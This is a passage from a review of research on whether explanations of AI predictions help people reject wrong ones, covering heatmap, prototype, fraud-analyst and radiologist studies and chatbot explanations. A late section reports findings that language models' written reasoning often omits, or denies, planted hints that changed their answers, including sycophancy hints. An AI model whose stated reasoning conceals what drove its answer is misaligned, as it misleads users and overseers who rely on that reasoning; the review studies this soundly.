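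When shown random highlighting, people who had made the same mistake as the 76% classifier corrected it in 19% of cases, compared with 9% when influential words were highlighted and 5% without highlighting. People shown random highlighting also more often abandoned right answers that the classifier agreed with, in 5% of cases rather than 1%. The nonsensical highlighting seems to have made people doubt the classifier in general, which helped when it was wrong. Some of these changes may also be inconsistency, since everyone labelled the same tweets twice.

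Papenmeier and colleagues found that participants did not trust the classifier with 3% accuracy, whatever explanation they saw. This is poor evidence on whether explanations can mislead people, because the classifier contradicted common sense on nearly every tweet and participants could see that it was bad without an explanation.

### Working out what the model got wrong

Users who already know that a model was wrong may also want an explanation to show them how it went wrong. *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (Shen and Huang, 2020) tested whether explanations do this, using 150 crowd workers and photographs that an image classifier had mislabelled. The workers saw each photograph with its correct label, learned that an algorithm had misidentified it, and had to pick the algorithm's wrong label from a list that also had four random labels. Some workers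 also saw five heatmaps of the photograph, made by three methods.

In the first experiment, workers picked the model's wrong label in 81% of cases without heatmaps and 73% with them. However, each condition used a different set of 100 photographs, and most workers took part in both. The second experiment fixed these problems by showing the same 200 photographs to two separate groups of workers. Accuracy was 73% without heatmaps and 63% with them. The differences in both experiments were significant. Shen and Huang also sorted the errors into five types by hand.

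| Likely cause of the error | Photographs | Accuracy without heatmaps | Accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model used only part of the object | 44 | 52% | 57% |
| Model labelled another object in the picture | 20 | 71% | 74% |
| Model confused similar-looking objects | 112 | 84% | 66% |
| Model relied on the setting | 18 | 59% | 41% |
| Reference label was itself wrong | 6 | 77% | 67% |

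The fourth row covers spurious signals. In Shen and Huang's example, the classifier labelled a bathroom "shower curtain" although the picture may not have contained one. Workers with heatmaps did significantly worse on these errors, as they had in the first experiment (54% with heatmaps and 75% without), even though a heatmap that marks the bathroom ought to make such an error easier to understand. The second experiment included only 18 such photographs, so this result is less secure than the overall one. The small gains in the first two rows were not significant in either experiment.

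This task differs from deciding whether to accept a prediction. Every label was wrong and the workers knew it, so the results don't show whether heatmaps help people notice errors. Workers without heatmaps could also do well by choosing the option that looked most like the object, since the alternatives were random. All five heatmaps appeared together, so a confusing one could have offset the benefit of a useful one. Still, the experiments suggest that people may be worse at inferring which wrong label the model had given when they look at a set of heatmaps than when they look only at the photograph.

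In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) asked people to tell right predictions from wrong ones, in studies with nearly 1,000 participants and four kinds of visual explanation. Two were heatmaps, and the other two justified a prediction by matching parts of the image to prototypes, which are patches from the training images. One of the prototype models, ProtoPNet, recognises 200 species of bird and has ten prototypes for each. It scores how closely parts of a new photograph resemble each prototype, and predicts the species with the highest weighted total. A user who sees that the model has matched a wing to a tree branch might therefore reject the prediction.

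In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that it was correct. They found 60% of the explanations of wrong predictions convincing. The researchers interpret this as confirmation bias, but no group judged the predictions without explanations, so the figure alone does not establish that the explanations caused participants to believe the wrong predictions.

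Another task avoided this problem. Participants saw four predictions for the same image, each with its explanation, and had to choose the correct one. The researchers hid the class names so that people could not rely on what they already knew. Accuracy was about 40%, compared with 25% for guessing. The explanations therefore helped people somewhat, but they still chose a wrong prediction more often than the right one. Users who can see the class names and know something about the subject might do better.

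*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that HIVE tests prototypes unfairly because it hides the similarity scores and divides the prototypes by class, whereas many prototype models compare an image with the prototypes of all classes at once. It also considers people's fine-grained ratings of vague qualities unreliable. The objection about similarity scores is reasonable, since a low score might warn a user about a bad match. But Kim and colleagues simplified the display because people in their pilot studies had struggled with the full version, and an explanation that users cannot follow is unlikely to help them find errors. The objection about prototypes also does not apply to the results for heatmaps.

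The participants still liked having explanations. They said they would switch to a model without explanations only if it was at least 6.2 to 10.9 percentage points more accurate, depending on the situation.

### Experiments that found no difference

In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues showed 300 people short descriptions of real individuals. Half the participants predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and the others predicted whether a person had a high income. For each task, 50 people worked without AI help, 50 saw an AI's prediction, and 50 saw the prediction with a rule that explained it. Each rule, called an anchor, listed a few of the individual's features. As long as those stayed the same, changing the other features would hardly ever alter the prediction.

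Each participant judged 50 randomly chosen cases and learned the right answer after each one. The AI was right about 84% of the time on income and 69% on reoffending, so on average people saw about 8 wrong predictions on income and 15 on reoffending. They followed the AI significantly more often when it was right than when it was wrong, so they had some ability to tell right predictions from wrong ones. The explanations did not significantly change that ability or how often people followed the AI overall.

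This null result is more informative than most because participants saw more errors and the selection of cases varied from person to person. But Alufaisan and colleagues planned the sample to have at least an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so they could have missed a small one. Explanations may have done harm on the reoffending task, where 10 of the 50 people who saw only predictions were more accurate than the AI, compared with 3 of the 50 who also saw explanations. An exact test gives a p-value of about 0.07, so this difference may be due to chance.

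Another possibility is that people barely look at the explanations. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Their analysis covers 283 participants, who each judged 15 students, first alone and then with a suggestion from an AI that was right about 11 of them. One group saw no explanation. The others saw which facts about the student had mattered most to the AI's suggestion, shown as highlights in the data table, a bar chart or sentences.

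Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction inside one explanation, telling participants to choose the incorrect option. Of the people who received this test and had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed the instruction. In 45% of all cases, participants spent less than five seconds on their final decision. The test was harsh because the instruction always appeared with an easy case in which the AI agreed with the participant's own correct answer, so people had little reason to read further. The researchers accept that they hid it too well.

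An explanation can't correct a mistake that the user and the AI share if the user stops reading once she sees that the AI agrees with her. Participants took about 46% less time over their final decision when the AI agreed with them than when it disagreed, other things being equal, and they abandoned an answer that the AI agreed with in only 0.68% of cases. Their final accuracy was 72.3%, up from 65.5% before they saw the AI's suggestions but no better than the AI's own 73%.

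These results fit a broader 2026 reanalysis by Berger and colleagues, in which 16 groups with explanations showed no clear overall gain in telling right predictions from wrong ones. Both suggest that explanations of conventional classifiers have little effect on this ability on average. Explanations could still help in particular tasks, such as the book reviews in Bansal and colleagues' study or the experiment on identifying trees from their leaves.

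### Doctors and fraud analysts

Nearly all of these participants were laypeople. Experts might get more from the same explanations, but the studies of experts are much smaller. In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*, Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024) asked six radiologists to rate from 1 to 5 how likely lung nodules in CT images were to be malignant. Each radiologist rated 36 nodules with a model's help, and the researchers chose the nodules so that the model was wrong about half of them.

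The radiologists saw only the model's prediction for 12 of the nodules. For another 12, they also saw its scores for features that radiologists use themselves, such as how round the nodule was and how sharp its edge was. For the last 12, they saw the prediction, the scores and an example image for each feature. When the model was right, the radiologists did best with scores and images together. When it was wrong, they did worse with scores and images than with the prediction alone, while scores without images made little difference. Their confidence in wrong predictions tended to rise as the explanation became fuller.

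This is the same pattern as in the beer reviews, but among specialists, most of whom assess such nodules daily. The result is very uncertain. Each type of display had only six wrong predictions, which gives 36 judgements from six people. The nodules also differed between displays, so those shown with example images may have been harder. The radiologists saw a single flat image of each nodule, without the patient's history or the three-dimensional view they normally use, and Gallée and colleagues suggest that this could have made them easier to persuade. The model was right 93% of the time, so radiologists using it in practice would see far fewer errors than they did in the study.

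Larger medical studies often do not report results separately for wrong predictions. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI's predictions and 88.5% when SmoothGrad heatmaps accompanied the predictions. The last increase was not significant, and these averages do not separate right predictions from wrong ones. The experiment was one of only eight studies (15.7%) that the review rated as having a low risk of bias.

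*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a positive result, but participants saw only correct advice, so an explanation that merely persuaded people to agree would have looked just as good. Bansal and colleagues list eight earlier experiments with a similar problem. People given an AI's predictions and explanations did better than people alone, but in every case the AI alone would have done better still, so people could have improved simply by accepting more of its predictions.

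The study closest to ordinary working conditions is *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, by Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues. In it, three professional fraud analysts reviewed real online purchases, which they could approve, decline or pass to a senior colleague. They saw 500 purchases with only the transaction data, 500 with a model's fraud score added, and 500 with each of five kinds of explanation. Three of these came from real methods, including LIME. The other two were placebos, one highlighting random features and the other highlighting irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of an internet address.

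The researchers measured the revenue that wrong decisions cost as a percentage of the revenue that perfect decisions would have earned.

| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Fraud identified |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction data only | 9.5% | 48.6% |
| Data and fraud score | 8.9% | 49.3% |
| Score with a real explanation (three methods) | 9.7% to 11.6% | 38.4% to 40.5% |
| Score with random features | 9.0% | 38.7% |
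| Score with irrelevant features | 9.7% | 29.9% |

Amarasinghe and colleagues found no evidence that the explanations helped. An earlier experiment with the same analysts had reported a significant gain in accuracy from explanations, but half of the purchases in that experiment were fraudulent, compared with 15% in the new study. The earlier experiment also counted every mistake equally, regardless of the purchase's value.

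The fall in the share of fraud identified is worrying, because missing a fraud is the costly error in this job, but it is weak evidence that the real explanations did harm. At a 15% fraud rate, each set of 500 purchases contained about 75 frauds, so a difference of ten points between two sets could easily be chance. The analysts also saw all the explanations after the other two conditions, so tiredness or habit could have contributed. Because a fraud score in the middle of the range is neither clearly right nor clearly wrong, these figures cannot show whether the analysts recognised particular errors by the model. The placebo comparison is still informative, because the analysts lost no more revenue with random features than with any of the real explanations.

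## What makes an error visible in an explanation

Most of the explanations in these experiments did little to help people reject wrong predictions, but others might do better. An explanation that looks wrong to a user is a useful warning only if such explanations come mainly with wrong predictions. It also helps if she can check the answer quickly, knows the subject well enough to recognise a bad reason, and notices what the explanation leaves out.

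### How much an odd explanation says about the prediction

An explanation is odd, for present purposes, if the reason it gives looks wrong to the user, like a heatmap that marks the background. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a prediction is wrong once she has seen an odd explanation:

P(wrong | odd) = P(odd | wrong) · P(wrong) / [P(odd | wrong) · P(wrong) + P(odd | right) · P(right)]

Suppose 20 of every 100 predictions are wrong, and odd explanations accompany 60% of the wrong predictions and 15% of the right ones. The user then sees 24 odd explanations, 12 with wrong predictions and 12 with right ones, so a prediction with an odd explanation has a 50% chance of being wrong, compared with 20% for all predictions. If the two rates were 25% and 20%, the user would see 5 odd explanations with wrong predictions and 16 with right ones, and a prediction with an odd explanation would have only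 a 24% chance of being wrong.

The table also shows what happens if she rejects every prediction with an odd explanation and answers those cases herself, assuming she is right 70% of the time whether or not the model was right.

| | Odd explanations: 60% of wrong, 15% of right | Odd explanations: 25% of wrong, 20% of right |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of error after an odd explanation | 50% | 24% |
| Chance of error after an ordinary explanation | 11% | 19% |
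| Discrimination (d′) | 1.29 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy of final answers | 85% | 79% |

In the second column she is less accurate than the model, which is right 80% of the time. She is wrong 30% of the time when she answers alone, so overriding the model improves her accuracy only when its chance of error is above 30%.

How useful the warning is also depends on how often the model is wrong. If a model is wrong only 5% of the time, an odd explanation of the more informative kind would raise the chance of an error to 17%, so five out of six such warnings would be false alarms.

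Real explanations can be much less informative than the ones in the first column. In Gao and colleagues' study of photographs of men and women, unsound heatmaps accompanied 75% of the wrong labels and 50% of the right ones. A label with an unsound heatmap therefore had a 25% chance of being wrong, compared with 18% for labels overall.

### Why making explanations plausible can hide errors

Developers often judge an explanation by its plausibility, such as by measuring how much a heatmap overlaps with the area a doctor has outlined. *The XAI alignment problem* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2023) argues that this is a mistake, because people generally take a plausible explanation as a sign that the conclusion is right, but post hoc methods do nothing to make plausibility a sign that an AI prediction is right.

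Making explanations more plausible can help or hurt, depending on what the developers change. If they train the model to use the same areas of the image as doctors, it may make fewer mistakes. But if they keep the model and switch to an explanation method that produces more sensible-looking heatmaps, the model makes the same mistakes and users have less reason to suspect them. In the example above, a new method might cut odd explanations from 60% to 10% of the wrong predictions and from 15% to 5% of the right ones. Users would probably like the new explanations better, but 18 of the 20 errors would now come without an odd explanation to warn them, compared with 8 before.

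Two other papers object to plausibility as a goal, for different reasons. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that people's prior knowledge of a task is independent of the model, so whether an explanation agrees with that knowledge reveals little about how the model works. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) argues that plausibility serves an explainer who wants to persuade, whereas the user wants to understand the decision, even when the decision is correct.

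Jin and colleagues also prove that if an explanation's plausibility is unrelated to whether the model is right, a person who uses it to decide which predictions to accept cannot be more accurate than the better of the two alone. She is in effect choosing at random between the model's answers and her own. If she accepts 60% of the predictions of a model that is right 80% of the time, and is right 70% of the time herself, her accuracy will be 76%. The proof assumes that only the explanation affects her choice. A doctor who knows which cases she finds easy could outperform the model even with useless explanations, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that real users have more options than the proof covers.

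Their evidence that doctors respond to plausibility comes from the study in which 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours with an AI's help and rated, from 0 to 10, how well each heatmap matched their own clinical judgement. The average rating was 6.5 for the 649 decisions in which they agreed with the AI and 3.8 for the 95 in which they disagreed. This fits the theory, but a doctor who had already reached the AI's answer would have agreed with it anyway and may have rated its heatmap more generously. The analysis adjusted for how easy each scan was but apparently not for the doctor's first answer.

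Jin and colleagues also compared 16 explanation methods on the same tumour task. Methods with more plausible heatmaps on average also produced more "misleading" explanations, meaning plausible ones for predictions that were probably wrong. This is not very surprising, because all the methods explained the same models' predictions, so a method that made every heatmap more plausible would almost automatically produce more misleading ones. Still, the result confirms that average plausibility is a poor basis for choosing a method.

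A better goal is for explanations to look more plausible when the prediction is right than when it is wrong. *Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2022) calls this "informative plausibility", meaning that a doctor's judgement of how reasonable an explanation looks should help her judge the quality of the decision. The other criteria in the guidelines are understandability, clinical relevance, truthfulness (faithfulness) and computational efficiency. The researchers tested 16 heatmap methods, and all of them fell short on truthfulness and informative plausibility.

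The evidence is mixed on whether explanations are less plausible when the prediction is wrong. In two medical imaging tasks, the researchers found no significant difference in plausibility between explanations of right and wrong predictions. In another analysis, also on tumours, they found correlations of about 0.3 to 0.4 between a heatmap's plausibility and the probability that the model gave to the correct grade. These results may be compatible. Among right predictions, the more confident ones may have more plausible heatmaps, which could partly explain the correlation but would not help a doctor find the wrong predictions. The tumour models also made only about eight errors each on 74 test scans, too few to detect a modest difference.

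### Making the answer cheaper to check

Even if an odd explanation leaves the user unsure, it can prompt her to check the answer. Whether she checks depends on how much effort it takes. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that people who accept wrong predictions are often making a strategic choice. In their cost-benefit model, people weigh the effort and benefits of doing the task themselves against those of relying on the AI.

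In a simple version of this model, a check that always finds an error is worth making if

p · L > c

where p is the chance that the prediction is wrong, L is the loss from accepting a wrong one, and c is the cost of checking. If a mistake costs 50 cents and 20% of predictions are wrong, a check saves 10 cents on average. A person who values the time it takes at 15 cents will sensibly skip it. An explanation can change her decision by reducing the cost of checking to 3 cents. It can also do so by looking odd. If an odd explanation raises the chance of an error to 50%, the check saves 25 cents on average and is worth making even at the original cost.

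Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their model in five experiments in which 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with a simulated AI's help. Over-reliance depended on the difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the payment for correct answers. Explanations that were easy to follow reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard to solve. Mazes suit this kind of help well because people can check a proposed exit just by following the path drawn to it and seeing whether it crosses a wall.

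Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that explanations in other studies may have failed partly because they did not make checking much easier. This seems right for the beer reviews in Bansal and colleagues' experiment. Highlighted phrases might save a reader a few seconds, but she still has to read the review to find out whether it is positive overall. A heatmap that explains a prediction of a bird's species saves even less time, since a person who doesn't know the species has to look it up either way.

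Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) argue more generally that explanations are useful only to the extent that they let a person verify the prediction. On this view, an accurate account of the model's reasoning does not help unless the user can use it to check the prediction. They add that most decision tasks do not allow easy verification whatever the explanation, so better explanation methods would have limited benefits.

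*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example of a checkable explanation from a trivia tournament. A question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One AI explained the right method but got the arithmetic wrong, and answered "carbon" with 93% confidence. Anyone who knows that boron is element 5 and fluorine is element 9 can see that the answer should be element 7, nitrogen. The team kept its own correct answer, but the explanation may not have been the reason, because a second AI had also said nitrogen.

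Across the tournament, players abandoned their own wrong answers 12% more often when explanations cited specific clues from the question. This suggests that checkable evidence can help people accept a right suggestion, but it does not show that such evidence helps them reject a wrong one. The researchers also did not assign explanations at random. Sixteen AI systems wrote their own, and those that cited clues may have differed in other ways.

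People may not check an explanation even when checking is easy. In *Explanations considered harmful*, by Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues, 22 master's students in artificial intelligence solved 19 logic puzzles with advice from a simulated chatbot. The advice was right on 13 puzzles, but on 6 of these it came with an irrelevant explanation. One puzzle asked which word did not belong in a list. The chatbot correctly picked "flowers", but explained that the other words were colours, when they were names of flowers.

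The students were significantly less accurate when correct advice came with an irrelevant explanation than when it came with a good one. Cabitza and colleagues infer that the students did not check the advice, even though a proposed answer to a logic puzzle is easy to check. But these puzzles were moderate to hard, so checking may not have been so easy. The good and irrelevant explanations also came with different puzzles, and one set may have been harder.

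It also made sense for students who could not solve a puzzle to distrust advice that came with an irrelevant explanation. All 6 wrong answers in the experiment were among the 12 with irrelevant explanations. The advice was therefore wrong 50% of the time when the explanation was irrelevant, compared with 32% overall and never when the explanation was good. Distrusting it still led to mistakes on the 6 puzzles where the explanation was irrelevant but the advice was right.

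### Knowing enough to recognise a bad reason

Whether an explanation seems odd depends partly on the user. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making with Explanations*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked people to think aloud while they worked on two prediction tasks with an AI's help. They found that people overrode the AI because of intuitions about the right answer, about which features should matter, and about what the AI was likely to get wrong.

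Explanations that scored the features behind a prediction did not improve people's decisions and increased over-reliance. With explanations that showed similar examples, people made better decisions than with feature-based ones, and did better than either people or the AI alone. This is likely because a user can fault an example just by noticing that it differs from the case in front of her, while faulting feature weights requires an opinion on how much each feature should count, which a layperson may not have. But examples do not always help, and the radiologists in Gallée and colleagues' small study did worse on wrong predictions when they saw example images.

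Jin and colleagues describe a heatmap on a brain scan that shows only which region led to the prediction "high-grade tumour". To understand it, a doctor has to recognise that the region shows enhancement, meaning it looks brighter after an injection of contrast dye, and know that enhancement suggests a high-grade tumour. If the marked region is sensible, she fills in these steps without effort. This is a risk when the prediction is wrong, because she may supply a good reason that played no part in the model's prediction.

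If a heatmap marks a region outside the tumour, a doctor may know of no medical reason for that region to affect the prediction. The model may have made a mistake, or it may have found a real sign of high-grade tumours that medicine has not yet recognised, and she cannot tell which from the heatmap. The neurosurgeons in Jin and colleagues' research found irrelevant regions confusing, so they preferred heatmaps that missed some important regions to heatmaps that marked irrelevant ones. A developer who followed their preferences might remove the explanations most likely to help them notice a wrong prediction.

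Describing a model's reason in words could make it easier to judge. Jin and colleagues give the example of a classifier that tells bees from flies. If a heatmap marks a vague area around the insect, the user may not know how to interpret it. With a caption that names the flower as the model's reason, anyone who knows that flies also visit flowers can see that the reason is bad. Jin and colleagues have not tested this proposal on users, and it depends on the caption accurately describing what the model used.

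Even people who know the subject well may miss an AI's errors if they look for the wrong signs. The players in Gor and colleagues' study were experienced competitors, some of whom had appeared on national game shows. Coherent reasoning and a correct understanding of the question predicted that an AI's answer was right, but the players trusted superficial similarity to the question and the presence of quotations. An explanation can warn people of an error only if the features that make them doubt it are ones that accompany errors.

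### Noticing what the explanation leaves out

An explanation can be accurate and easy to follow and still omit the fact that would have exposed the error. Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested whether people notice such omissions. They showed 200 people, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning, four explanations of simple models that predicted a person's risk of a chronic disease:

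- **Feature importance** was a bar chart of how much each measurement mattered to the model overall.
- **A decision surface** was a plot of how the prediction would change if two of the measurements changed.
- **A counterfactual** was a sentence naming a change that would have led to a different prediction, such as lower glucose and body mass index.
- **Model architecture** was the whole model, drawn as a decision tree or written out as an equation.

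All four explanations were faithful because they came directly from the models. For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation". The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them, so "cannot infer" was always correct for the other. The table shows how often people answered correctly. The three approximate figures are calculated from the study's regression coefficients.

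| | Stated information | Omitted information |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| Model architecture | 50% | about 27% |

People often drew conclusions that the explanations did not support. The researchers' software had picked the two measurements in the decision surface at random from those the model used, but many participants concluded that they were the most important. With feature importance, many thought they could tell whether a higher value would raise or lower the predicted risk, although the bars show only how much each measurement matters.

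That second mistake could easily hide an error. A bar chart for the pneumonia model would have listed asthma as an important feature, as a doctor would expect, but it would not have shown that the model treated asthma as a sign of lower risk. A doctor who assumed that the model treated asthma as a sign of higher risk would have found the chart reassuring.

Xuan and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that explanations that are easier to understand are also more misleading. Counterfactuals were hard to understand, and people were significantly better at recognising omissions in them than in the other three explanations. But model architecture was just as hard to understand, and people did not recognise its omissions significantly more often than those of the two easy explanations. People who scored well on the information the explanations stated were also not significantly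 worse at recognising omissions.

The low scores probably also reflect a reluctance to answer "cannot infer". Participants chose it in fewer than a quarter of their answers, although it was correct half the time. By the approximate figures above, they chose it about 27% of the time when it was correct and 19% when it was wrong, so they were only slightly able to tell what was missing. For feature importance and model architecture, participants who missed the omission were significantly more confident than those who recognised it.

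The results show that people overlook gaps in explanations, but not how often this leads them to accept a wrong prediction, because every prediction in this study was correct and participants did not have to accept or reject any of them. Xuan and colleagues suggest stating an explanation's limits and adding a second explanation to fill the gaps, but they tested neither.

### Bad reasons for answers that nobody can check

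The asthma rule is hard to reconcile with Fok and Weld's claim that explanations help only by making predictions verifiable. A doctor can't check whether a newly arrived pneumonia patient will die, and reading the rule doesn't make this easier, but it does show the doctor that the model has a bad reason for predicting a low risk. If explanations can reveal bad reasons like this one, they may be useful for many predictions about the future, which are among the hardest to verify.

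A defender of the verifiability account could reply that a bad reason does not make the answer wrong, as with the photograph of the man and the bicycle, and that the asthma rule was a reason to reject whole models rather than one patient's score. Fok and Weld distinguish between judging reliance by whether the decision turned out to be right and judging it by whether relying on the AI was a sensible strategy. Rejecting a right prediction that rests on a bad reason fails the first standard but may meet the second.

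Bayes' rule supports the objection in principle. If odd explanations accompany wrong predictions four times as often as right ones, an odd explanation is useful evidence that the prediction is wrong, even when no one can check the answer. But it is still uncertain whether faithful explanations of real models are ever this informative when the answer can't be checked, and whether people would use them well if they were.

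Existing experiments have not shown what makes an error visible in an explanation. Alufaisan and colleagues found no benefit from explaining predictions of reoffending, which participants could not check, but they did not establish that the explanations looked worse when the predictions were wrong. The law students in Lakkaraju and Bastani's study clearly reacted to the use of race and gender, but they were judging a whole model, and nobody measured whether they could identify its wrong predictions.

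A better test would use outcomes that the researchers know but the participants cannot check, such as whether past students graduated. The researchers would train a model to rely on a spurious signal in some cases, then show its predictions to three groups. One group would see only the predictions, another would also see faithful explanations that name the signal, and the third would also see explanations of the same length that leave it out. The researchers would also need two sets of cases, one in which the signal accompanies mostly wrong predictions and one in which it accompanies right and wrong predictions equally often.

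If explanations help only by letting people verify predictions, all three groups should be about equally good at telling right predictions from wrong ones in both sets. If bad reasons are useful in themselves, people who see the signal named should do better in the first set but gain nothing in the second, where rejecting predictions based on that signal would mean rejecting right ones as often as wrong ones.

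## Explanations written by language models

A language model can explain its answer in ordinary sentences, so the user does not have to interpret a heatmap or a list of weights. A sentence could name a bad reason outright, like the caption saying that the flower led the classifier to label an insect a bee. But *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the explanations chatbots usually give describe why the answer is correct, and not necessarily why the model produced it.

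A language model's explanation can hide its mistake, because the same model that gave the wrong answer also writes the argument for it. LIME showed that the "Atheism" classifier relied on header words such as "Posting" and "Host". A language model that chose the same label because of those words could justify it by quoting the post's remarks about religion, and the reader would see nothing odd.

Text has an advantage over a heatmap because a complete argument for a wrong answer must contain a false statement or a faulty step. Valid reasoning from true statements cannot lead to a false conclusion. A reader can find the flaw even if the argument had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Anyone who knew the atomic numbers of boron and fluorine could see where the trivia AI's arithmetic went wrong. But finding the flaw takes knowledge and effort, and people may not look for it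 if the argument is fluent.

The way developers train language models may make this worse. Kim and colleagues note that people tend to prefer long, detailed answers and that developers often fine-tune models on human preferences. Palod and colleagues suggest that this training is why arguments for wrong answers are so persuasive, but neither group tested the idea.

### Reasoning that leaves out its cause

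Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they give an answer. Because the reasoning comes first, it looks like a record of how the model reached the answer. To test whether it is, researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, so the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

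In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) tested how models respond to text suggesting a particular answer. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), the text shifted the models' answers significantly, but their written reasoning did not mention it. Later research on reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought, found cases where a hint in the question affected a model's answer but the model wrote that it saw no hint. Of two such models that Chen and colleagues tested in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, as Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me*.

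Young then tested 12 newer models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint between 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of the time, depending on the model. Unfaithful reasoning was therefore still common in early 2026. The rate also varied by hint, and acknowledgment averaged 53.9% for sycophancy hints, which invite the model to agree with someone's opinion. These hints resemble ordinary use, since people often reveal what they think when they ask a question. If a user's opinion is wrong, the model may repeat it and argue for it without mentioning that she influenced the answer.

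*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes this way of measuring faithfulness, arguing that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The objection is fair, because any short account of a decision leaves something out and can still be true. But it makes little difference to someone trying to catch a wrong answer. Mentioning the hint would have warned them, and Xuan and colleagues' participants rarely noticed what an explanation had omitted. A better reason for caution about the acknowledgment rates is that the hints were planted, so the rates do not show how often written reasoning omits the causes of ordinary mistakes.

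### Checking claims with ChatGPT

Unfaithful explanations would matter less if readers could reliably find the flaw in an argument for a wrong answer. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* with 80 crowd workers, who each judged whether 20 claims were true. The claims came from a dataset whose writers had tried to make them hard to verify. One group of 16 people saw only the claims. Another also read ten relevant paragraphs from Wikipedia, and a third instead read a short explanation from ChatGPT, which gave a verdict and reasons. ChatGPT had received the same ten paragraphs, and its verdict was right for 78% of the claims.

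| What people saw | Accuracy overall | When ChatGPT was right | When ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Claim and Wikipedia paragraphs | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| Claim and ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |

People were as accurate overall with explanations as with the paragraphs, and they took 1 minute per claim instead of 2.5. But people who read a wrong explanation accepted ChatGPT's verdict 65% of the time and did worse than people who had no help. Compared with the paragraphs, explanations raised accuracy by 8 percentage points when ChatGPT was right and lowered it by 19 when it was wrong, so they improve overall accuracy only if the model is right more than about 70% of the time.

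People spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, which suggests that the wrong ones did not seem odd to them. Many said they found the explanations convincing, especially those that quoted Wikipedia, or that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic.

These results are weaker evidence about the explanations themselves. No group saw ChatGPT's verdict without its reasons, so the verdict alone might have misled people just as much. Each person also saw only four or five wrong explanations on average, or roughly 70 judgments for the group.

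Si and colleagues gave two other groups help designed to reduce over-reliance. One group saw both the paragraphs and the explanation. The other saw two texts by ChatGPT, one for the claim and one against it. If the arguments on one side are bad, readers have a good reason to choose the other. For example, one true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune, which has more than 13 moons. The text against it argued that plans for future missions meant that more than one spacecraft had already visited, and that Neptune's 14 known moons contradicted "more than 13".

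Both designs significantly reduced over-reliance, but neither made people more accurate than the paragraphs alone did. The reduction in the group with opposing texts is also less impressive than it sounds, because those people saw no verdict from ChatGPT to defer to, although they could still choose the wrong side.

### Contradictions and sources

Kim and colleagues looked for features of the text that might help readers notice wrong answers. They first watched 16 people think aloud as they used ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. Participants became suspicious when the answers contradicted themselves, and asked for sources to check details. One said more explanation would make ChatGPT easier to rely on.

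The researchers then ran an experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with the help of an invented chatbot called Theta. They prepared its responses in advance with real systems, so they could control whether each answer was right, whether it included an explanation, and whether it linked to sources. Each participant saw every combination of these features.

Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources made people rely less on wrong answers and more on right ones, though the increase was smaller than with explanations. People relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself than when the explanation was consistent or absent. This is good evidence that an explanation can help people distrust a wrong answer if the explanation contains a flaw they notice.

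However, only 3 of the 12 explanations of wrong answers contained a contradiction, so the result depends on those three. The researchers also used contradictions that had arisen naturally instead of adding them to some explanations and not others, so people may have doubted those answers for other reasons.

The reason the sources helped is less clear. Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, note that participants opened a source only 22% to 28% of the time. They suggest that the credibility of the linked sites may have mattered more than the information on them. But a credible-looking link should make a wrong answer more convincing. Participants relied less on wrong answers when they saw sources, which suggests that some opened the links and found the correct answer. Kim and colleagues had checked that the sources were accurate, but they cite research showing that real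 chatbots often link to sources that do not support their statements, so links may help less in practice.

Explanations and sources also made people more confident in their own answers and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. This could make over-reliance harder to correct, because users stop looking for errors.

### Arguments on both sides of an exam answer

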